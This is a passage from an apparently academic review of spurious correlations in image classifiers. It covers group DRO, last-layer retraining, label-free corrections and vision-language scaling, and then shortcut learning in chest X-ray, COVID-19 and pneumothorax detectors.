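Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained at each step on whichever group had the highest loss, could be unstable. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight. If $\eta$ were 0.1, the weight of a group with a loss of 2 would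 grow by 22% per step relative to that of a group with no loss, and by a factor of more than seven over ten such steps. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes through the data. It needs a group label for every training image, but the trained network can classify new images without group labels.

Large networks can reduce the training loss to nearly zero in every group, including the worst one, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. With default settings, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the paper's discussion says that it brought no improvement at these settings.

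Sagawa and colleagues then used regularisation to keep the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. One method was a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was to stop training early, after a single pass through the training set.

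| Training | Waterbirds: worst group, training | Waterbirds: worst group, test | Waterbirds: average, test | CelebA: worst group, training | CelebA: worst group, test | CelebA: average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, default settings | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group DRO, default settings | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
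| Group DRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Standard, one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

A regularised network can't fit every training image. Under standard training, its errors concentrate in the rarest group, where they add least to the average loss, so regularisation makes worst-group accuracy even lower. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high in the rare group, and because the regularised network can no longer memorise individual images, most of that accuracy carries over to new ones.

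After one pass of standard training, the network got only 6.7% of the worst group right, though its average accuracy was 93.8%. Calling every bird a landbird would have given an average of about 77%, so the network must have first learned to rely mostly on the background, much as the networks trained on Coloured MNIST relied on colour early in training.

Even with a strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to that of the 3,500 landbirds on land. The algorithm then continues to prioritise the rare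 group after its actual loss has fallen below the others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ was too large and made the network worse on landbirds on land.

A simpler correction is to draw training images from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with standard training and group DRO after tuning all three. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the gain on both datasets therefore comes from giving the rare groups more weight, and adjusting the weights during training adds a few points. On their language task, however, equal sampling did worse than standard training,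 while group DRO did much better.

In the tuned comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%. Among a thousand birds with the same mix of groups as the training set, standard training would misclassify about 30 and group DRO about 65. Only about 12 of the thousand would be waterbirds on land, and group DRO would reduce the mistakes on these from about four to at most one. Group DRO is therefore the better choice only if mistakes on the rare group are especially serious, or if that group will be more common in use than it was in training.

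Group DRO does not need perfect group labels to improve worst-group accuracy. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training under the same penalty.

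### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, but retraining only the last layer may be enough. The earlier layers of an image classifier compute a list of numbers, called features, from the image. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the earlier layers from standard training and retrains only the last one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Kirichenko and colleagues got results similar to those of group DRO with a balanced set a quarter the size of the original training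 set.

Retraining the last layer can change how much each feature counts, but it can't create new features. If retraining makes the network much better at recognising waterbirds on land, the earlier layers must already have been extracting information about the bird, and the original last layer must have been giving too much weight to the background. This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence that a network can eventually learn the true rule while still keeping the spurious cue.

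However, retraining the last layer leaves the background features in the network, and the new layer may still use them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and examined why it works. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations, so higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has stopped using the cue.

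The method also needs enough images that the network has not already memorised. When Delzer and Bender tested it with only eight images per group, all from the original training set, it usually helped little. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended held-out images, but Delzer and Bender used training images so that every method had the same data. The method did better on their photographs of ovarian follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had not memorised them all. It raised worst-group accuracy there from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method they tried.

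### Corrections when no one has labelled the groups

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to identify the cue and label it in at least some of the images. *Learning from Failure* avoids these labels by giving more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Delzer and Bender compared more recent methods under harder conditions than the original Waterbirds and CelebA experiments. Apart from the follicle data, each of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of the CelebA hair-colour task, 98% of the blond people were women, while the non-blond people were half women and half men. This version had only eight blond men for training and two for validation.

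The table shows the results for this version. The average is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, each counted equally.

| Method | Needs group labels | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | yes | 76.9% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 77.2% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC | yes | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 78.6% | 66.1% |
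| CFKD | no | 87.2% | 67.9% |

Group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with the full CelebA training set, but only 43.0% in Delzer and Bender's experiments. The main reason is probably that Delzer and Bender's training set had eight blond men instead of 1,387. They also used a smaller network without pretrained weights and applied group DRO only after standard training had finished, when the losses were often already very small.

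The two ClArC methods use the labelled images to find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from the features of every image. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction. Both depend on finding the right direction, which is difficult with so few conflicting images.

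Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates training examples for the groups that have too few. An image generator alters a training picture just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. Suppose the generator makes a blond woman look like a man while leaving her hair blond, and the network changes its prediction to "not blond". The teacher rejects the new prediction, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with the label "blond".

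CFKD had the highest average accuracy over groups in six of Delzer and Bender's nine tests, but the comparison favours it. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. To run the experiments automatically, Delzer and Bender instead used a second network that they had trained on data without the spurious correlation, which gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test. On one version of a dataset of tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

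CFKD's result on CelebA nevertheless supports the idea behind last-layer retraining. Delzer and Bender updated only the last layer when they trained on the altered pictures. The earlier layers were therefore the same as in the DFR experiment, yet worst-group accuracy was 67.9% with CFKD and 41.8% with DFR. The network must already have had features that could identify blond men much better than DFR's result suggested, but eight memorised images per group were not enough to make the last layer use them.

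Delzer and Bender also tried to create the missing group labels automatically with SpRAy, a method that maps which parts of each image influenced the network and then groups images with similar maps. It worked almost perfectly on simple artificial images where the cue was a bright or dark background. On the hair-colour task, it often grouped images by background colour instead of gender, and the researchers never got usable labels. Where it did produce labels, the sorting algorithms rarely found the right clusters, so the researchers had to draw most of them by hand. Someone who did not know the cue might not have recognised which clusters were right.

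A much simpler approach is to change the learning rate, an ordinary training setting that determines how far each update moves the network's weights. In 2025, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues reported in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations across many architectures and datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In one of their artificial tasks, each image contains two digits. The brighter digit is the spurious cue, and the dim one is the correct one to use. Networks trained with a high learning rate relied more on the dim digit.

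Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to confident mistakes on bias-conflicting examples. This makes sense because, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, confident mistakes change the weights a lot, while confident correct answers barely change them. The few conflicting examples can then dominate training.

Using a large learning rate requires no group labels, but choosing the best rate may, since an ordinary validation set contains the same correlation as the training set. However, Barsbey and colleagues argue that large learning rates already improve accuracy on ordinary image benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain hidden spurious correlations, so ordinary validation accuracy may still be a rough guide to choosing the rate.

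### Whether larger vision-language models do better

Vision-language models can name hair colours without training on CelebA, so they never learn from its mix of blond women and dark-haired men, but they may have learned similar correlations from the web. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 publicly available models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026). The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

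UrbanCars is a dataset of composed images with two spurious cues. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and sports cars, from country cars, such as jeeps and pickups. Each car appears on an urban or country background next to an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. A model does well on all eight only if neither the background nor the object misleads it.

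The first two rows of the table give rank correlations across the 194 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by size or by amount of training data gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and 0 would mean the two orders are unrelated. The last two rows compare models that differ only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
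|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from smaller to larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons in which accuracy rose / fell | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

Larger models were almost always better at ordinary object recognition, but their worst-group accuracy did not improve reliably. The average drop of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing model size lowers worst-group accuracy, because accuracy rose about as often as it fell. The 26 comparisons also come from only 11 series of models, which means that many comparisons share a model. In one series of four CLIP models, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest.

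ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to which model to use. Sarridis and colleagues describe three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% whose worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. UrbanCars has only two possible answers, so the third model did worse on its worst group than random guessing.

Sarridis and colleagues separated the images by how many cues conflicted with the car. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when the background and the object next to the car both matched it, but only 0.16 when both conflicted. They suggest that larger models become better at using context, which helps when the context is right. Most of the drop came from the object. The correlation fell to 0.25 when only the object conflicted, but was still 0.49 when only the background did.

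This seems to disagree with the CounterAnimal results, in which larger CLIP models had smaller drops and more data made little difference. This may be partly because CounterAnimal groups its pictures only by background, and model size still helped on UrbanCars when only the background conflicted. The two studies also agree more about the effect of data size than the correlation of 0.41 suggests. Models trained on LAION-400M averaged 60.3% on the worst group of UrbanCars, and those trained on LAION-2B, which is five times larger, averaged 62.2%. Models trained on far smaller datasets, of 13 to 128 million images, had the lowest averages.

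Both studies favour carefully selected training data. Sarridis and colleagues point to a 25-point gap between models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, and those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similar in size but unfiltered. They attribute the gap to curation alone, which is too strong a claim. In their table, models trained on DFN-2B, which comes from the same kind of filter, average 62.8%, compared with 78.7% for DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B. DFNDR-2B also adds a step called dataset reinforcement, and the models trained on the three datasets were of different types, so filtering may explain only a minor part of the gap.

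The best model on CelebA, a version of SigLIP, reached 89.2% accuracy on the worst group, about the same as group DRO trained on the full training set. It used no group labels and was not trained on CelebA. However, it was picked from 194 models by its score on this same test, so a developer who chose a model another way should expect lower accuracy.

### Problems with the benchmarks and the corrections

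Waterbirds and UrbanCars use artificial images. A bird pasted onto a forest may have visible edges or the wrong lighting and scale, and Waterbirds uses only four types of scene, so its results are limited evidence of how often a classifier would fail on real photographs of birds. But artificial images can't be the only cause of the failure, because classifiers trained the standard way were even less accurate on the worst group of CelebA, which consists of real photographs. Composing the images let Sagawa and colleagues put the same kinds of bird on both backgrounds and make as many test images of waterbirds on land as they needed.

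Wrong labels are another concern, especially in small groups. If three of the 56 waterbirds on land were really landbirds, more than 5% of the group would have the wrong label. Group DRO could make this worse, because a regularised network would keep a high loss on the mislabelled images and the algorithm would give their group more weight. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Some apparent errors on blond men may therefore be disagreements about what counts as blond.

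A more serious problem is that Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty strength, the constant $C$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. For Waterbirds they had also balanced the backgrounds in that set, and they acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier on a skewed set. A method that trains without group labels still depends on them if someone uses them to choose its settings.

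Delzer and Bender show how much this matters when conflicting images are scarce. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single image can change the average over four groups by 12.5 points. On the CelebA hair-colour task, P-ClArC scored best on the validation set when they applied it after the first layer of the network, but it worked best on the test set after the sixth. On the follicle data, they chose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on average over the groups, while a version that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%.

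Finally, correcting for one cue can make a network rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, who introduced UrbanCars in 2023, argue that this is a general problem when a dataset contains several shortcuts. It could happen with group DRO, for example, if the background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, but the developer has labelled only the background. A rule that classifies the car from the object alone is right 95% of the time in all four labelled groups, so it appears to work well. If the developer also labelled the object, there would be eight groups, and the same rule would get every image wrong in four of them.

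Labelling every cue solves this in principle, but the number of groups doubles with each two-valued cue, and the rarest groups become very small. In this example, both cues conflict with the car in only 0.25% of images, or about 12 images in a training set the size of Waterbirds. Labelling also requires knowing what the cues are. Delzer and Bender chose gender as the cue for their hair-colour task, but when SpRAy sorted the images by background colour, they concluded that the background was probably also correlated with hair colour. Group DRO with gender labels would not have corrected for the background.

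## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

In the CelebA experiments, the researchers could name the cue in advance, but in medical images the cue may be something no doctor would think to check. Hospitals use different X-ray machines and process their images differently, and some treat much sicker patients than others. A network that can identify which hospital an X-ray comes from can therefore use that to help predict the diagnosis, without using anything in the lungs.

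In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, including the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
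| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

The researchers trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. Each was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained using the method of CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector. No patient's images appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers used all the Indiana images as an external test set.

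### What the hospital alone predicts

Zech and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the share of X-ray pairs, one with pneumonia and one without, in which a network ranks the one with pneumonia higher. The last row of the table is for a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
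|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None (ranking by hospital) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

It is easy to check why ranking by hospital does so well. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $n$ the share of the other images that do. The rule ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability $p(1-n)$. It ties if both are from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives

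$$\text{AUC} = p(1-n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[pn + (1-p)(1-n)\right] = \frac{1+p-n}{2}$$

In the full data, $p$ is 0.915 and $n$ is 0.201, so the AUC should be about 0.86, as it was.

The jointly trained network reached 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on its Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on its NIH images. The combined score is higher because of the pairs that mix the two hospitals, which make up about three quarters of all pairs. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, which is about the same share that ranking by hospital alone gets right.

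A network can achieve some of this success without learning which hospital has more pneumonia. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays still ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly, by the same calculation. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

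The jointly trained network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined internal data to 0.815 on the Indiana images. The drop reflects an inflated internal score more than a loss of skill at a new hospital. The same network achieved about 0.815 within Mount Sinai, and its Indiana result was the best external result of the three networks. A doctor at either training hospital compares patients only within that hospital, and so would have found the network much less useful than expected from an AUC of 0.931.

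The false alarms show the same pattern. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The network then correctly cleared 70.6% of the X-rays without pneumonia on the combined set, but 45.1% on Mount Sinai's alone, 23.4% on NIH's and 23.0% on Indiana's. At Indiana, it found 38 of the 39 cases but raised a false alarm on about 2,900 of the other 3,768 X-rays.

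Networks did significantly worse on external data in three of the five comparisons. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at NIH, and the jointly trained network did worse at Indiana. Neither single-hospital network showed a significant drop at Indiana, but a test with 39 positive cases could easily miss one. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

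### Changing only where the pneumonia cases come from

The three hospital systems differ in many ways, so these results cannot show that the gap in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score. To isolate the effect of that gap, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of the patients in each cohort had pneumonia, with equal rates among men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. In the most uneven cohorts, one hospital supplied about 990 of the patients with pneumonia and the other supplied 10.

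They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from that cohort and on the Indiana images. The formula above gives the second column of the table.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC from ranking by hospital (calculated) | Internal AUC | External AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
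| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Internal AUC rose as the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates widened, whichever hospital had the higher rate. Sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain this, because AUC also rose when most of the pneumonia cases came from NIH. A network can raise its internal AUC by increasing the predicted risk for every image from the hospital with the higher rate, but this does not help at a third hospital. When the rates were equal, internal and external AUC were nearly the same.

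The external score falls from 0.732 for the balanced cohort to 0.641 for the cohort at the bottom of the table, which suggests that learning to recognise the hospital also made the networks worse at recognising pneumonia elsewhere. This fall is less certain than the internal rise because the two confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The significance tests at Indiana compared each network's external score with its own internal score, so they did not test the difference between the networks' external scores.

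Balancing the rates also corrects for the cue, much as sampling groups equally does on Waterbirds. It closed the gap here because the researchers knew the hospital was the cue. It also requires leaving out patients, and the real rate at Mount Sinai was nearly 30 times the rate at NIH.

### How a network recognises the hospital

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

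Zech and colleagues then made heat maps of the parts of the image that this network used. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the token differs between hospitals. These tokens stood out in the heat maps, but the network did not need them. When they divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cutting off the corners of an X-ray would not hide the hospital. The differences between hospitals' images could come from the machine, the image processing or file compression, like the traces of cameras that Ramos and colleagues found in photographs.

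The heat maps come from the network that identifies the hospital, not the networks that detect pneumonia. Later papers often blur this distinction. For example, a COVID-19 study discussed below cites Zech and colleagues for the finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. Their experiments actually showed that the token indicates the hospital, and that pneumonia detectors use the hospital when it predicts the disease. It is reasonable to infer that the token helped, but Zech and colleagues did not test whether changing it alters a pneumonia prediction.

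The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays of Mount Sinai's inpatients from those of its emergency patients without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

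The 34.2% pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai also reflects how the X-rays were labelled. Zech and colleagues used a text-analysis program to label the Mount Sinai X-rays from the radiologists' reports, and it marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels at the other two hospitals were stricter. A network that learned to score Mount Sinai images higher was therefore responding partly to sicker patients and partly to a looser definition of pneumonia, and the study could not separate the two.

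### COVID-19 detectors trained on separate collections

In the pneumonia data, both hospitals had some patients with the disease and many without it. But for the first COVID-19 detection datasets, developers took nearly all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease almost perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a dataset of this type to see what networks would learn from it. This dataset, Dataset I, combined the 112,120 NIH images, all from before the pandemic, with 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Of these 408, 312 showed patients with COVID-19. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital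 in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same region.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and used the other one as the external test.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the network's predictive performance, meaning its performance above chance, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The networks trained on the Valencia images lost even more, so taking positive and negative patients from one region had not removed the cues. The negative images still came from a different set of hospitals and an earlier period.

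A drop in performance on external data does not by itself show that a network relied on a cue, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. To test whether the network was too large and had overfitted, they tried a smaller network and a simple classifier built on fixed image features. Neither did better, with external AUCs of 0.70 or lower. They also tested whether predicting 14 other findings alongside COVID-19 had harmed the network's performance. Networks that predicted only COVID-19 still did worse on external data, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62.

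A third possibility was that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. Images in scientific papers usually show signs of the disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore retrained on Dataset II, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The internal AUC was 0.973 and the external AUC 0.74. The gap narrowed only slightly, so the difference in definitions may explain a little of the drop.

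### From heat maps to altered X-rays

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps of the COVID-19 detectors. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Their method gradually turns a reference image into the X-ray, adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each pixel along the way, and averages the results over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19.

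Researchers disagree about how far to trust saliency maps, so DeGrave and colleagues tested theirs. They took 100 X-rays that the network had classified as negative and replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each with the corresponding pixels of an average positive image. This changed the prediction more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. The high-scoring pixels therefore mattered to the prediction, but the test doesn't show what the network had recognised in them.

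They also trained image-translation networks to find differences that a saliency map might miss. One network turns negative X-rays into images that look as if they came from the positive collection, and another does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the translated images from real ones, which forces the translations to become convincing. Translating an image there and back must also return the original, which favours changing only what separates the collections. The translations made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and written notes, and changed the brightness along the borders.

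The COVID-19 detectors assigned most of the translated images to the opposite class from the original. Measured against the original labels, their AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 on Dataset I and 0.11 on Dataset II. This shows that the translations captured most of what the detectors used. However, the translations changed the lungs as well as the markers, so the result doesn't show which changes the detectors responded to.

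The most direct evidence comes from a counterfactual test in which DeGrave and colleagues swapped only the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50% and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Change to the X-ray | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after (calculated) |
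|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | one in a million → 50% |
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% → 99% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | one in 76,000 → 0.8% |

Pasting anything onto an X-ray might disturb a network, so they also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. They tested the effect of the shoulders because patients in the positive collection tended to have their shoulders at the upper edge of the image. Again, few random patches had as large an effect.

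The markers influenced the predictions but did not determine them. The positive image kept a 99% probability of COVID-19 with the wrong marker, so the network must also have used something else in the image, in the lungs or elsewhere. In another pair of images, where the saliency maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping the markers had no more effect than swapping random patches. These tests, on only a handful of X-rays, show that the detectors could use the markers and the position of the shoulders, but not how often an actual diagnosis would depend on them.

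Dataset I also rules out some common corrections. One popular approach is to train a network to ignore which collection an image comes from. If nearly all images from one collection show COVID-19 and none from the other do, a network that ignores the collection must also ignore the disease. Group DRO has a similar difficulty because it has no examples for one of its groups, NIH patients with COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing images the same way for patients with and without the disease, and recording details such as the hospital and the machine so developers can control for them.

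### How common these datasets were

DeGrave and colleagues had copied a widespread practice. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies up to October 2020, examined 61 in detail and concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use. The 2021 journal version covers 62 studies and reaches the same conclusion.

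Sixteen of the 61 studies compared images of adults with COVID-19 to images from a collection of pneumonia patients aged one to five. A network could score well on such data by telling children from adults. Many of the papers did not mention the children's ages.

Of the 61 studies, 47 used only internal tests, which would not have revealed this mistake. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of these the supposedly external dataset contained the collections used for training. Roberts and colleagues blame this kind of error on "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without noticing that one already contained another. The same X-ray can then end up in both the training and the test data, and a network can classify it from memory.

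Roberts and colleagues judged no model usable, but their reasons also included small samples, missing confidence intervals and poor documentation, so the verdict does not mean that every model had learned a spurious cue. They had already excluded 258 papers, some from leading journals, that lacked enough detail to be reproduced. Their review shows that the conditions for learning spurious cues were common, and DeGrave and colleagues show what networks learn under those conditions.

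### Why a good external score can still rest on a cue

An external test exposes a model's reliance on a cue only if the cue stops working at the new hospital. Doctors everywhere tend to X-ray very sick patients in bed, with the machine in front of them (an anteroposterior view) instead of behind them. Roberts and colleagues point out that a network might therefore link this view with severe disease. Such a network could pass external tests at every hospital and still be of little help with a patient who walks into the clinic with early symptoms.

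To look for such cues in their data, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray. The networks had AUCs of at least 0.949, even on the external dataset. They conclude that COVID-19 detectors could also use such information at new hospitals.

A cue helps on a new dataset only if it remains visible and predicts the disease in the same direction. The summary of the datasets shows that the direction of the X-ray fails the second condition. Anteroposterior views make up 26% of the positive collection and 40% of the negative one in Dataset I, but 58% and 5% in Dataset II. A network that learned to use this cue on one dataset would lose accuracy on the other, so it probably contributed to the drop. Sex would help in both datasets, because the share of men is about eight percentage points higher in the positive collection of each. The benefit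 would be small, since ranking patients by sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.54.

Patient positioning is a better candidate for a cue that works in both datasets. Average images of the collections show similar differences at the borders in both, and moving the shoulders in the images changed the networks' predictions. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. They reason that half of the performance was lost on external data and that part of the rest came from cues that work in both datasets. They may well be right, but they did not measure how much those cues contributed. The external AUC of 0.76 is therefore only an upper limit on what the network could achieve on these images using signs of the disease alone.

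### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The clearest case of a cue that exists at every hospital is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a different disease, pneumothorax. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. The drain lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain already in place, because doctors take further images to follow the treatment. The drain is large and easy to see, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint. An X-ray of an untreated pneumothorax, which shows no drain, is therefore a bias-conflicting example.

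In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

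| Test cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All cases of pneumothorax | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

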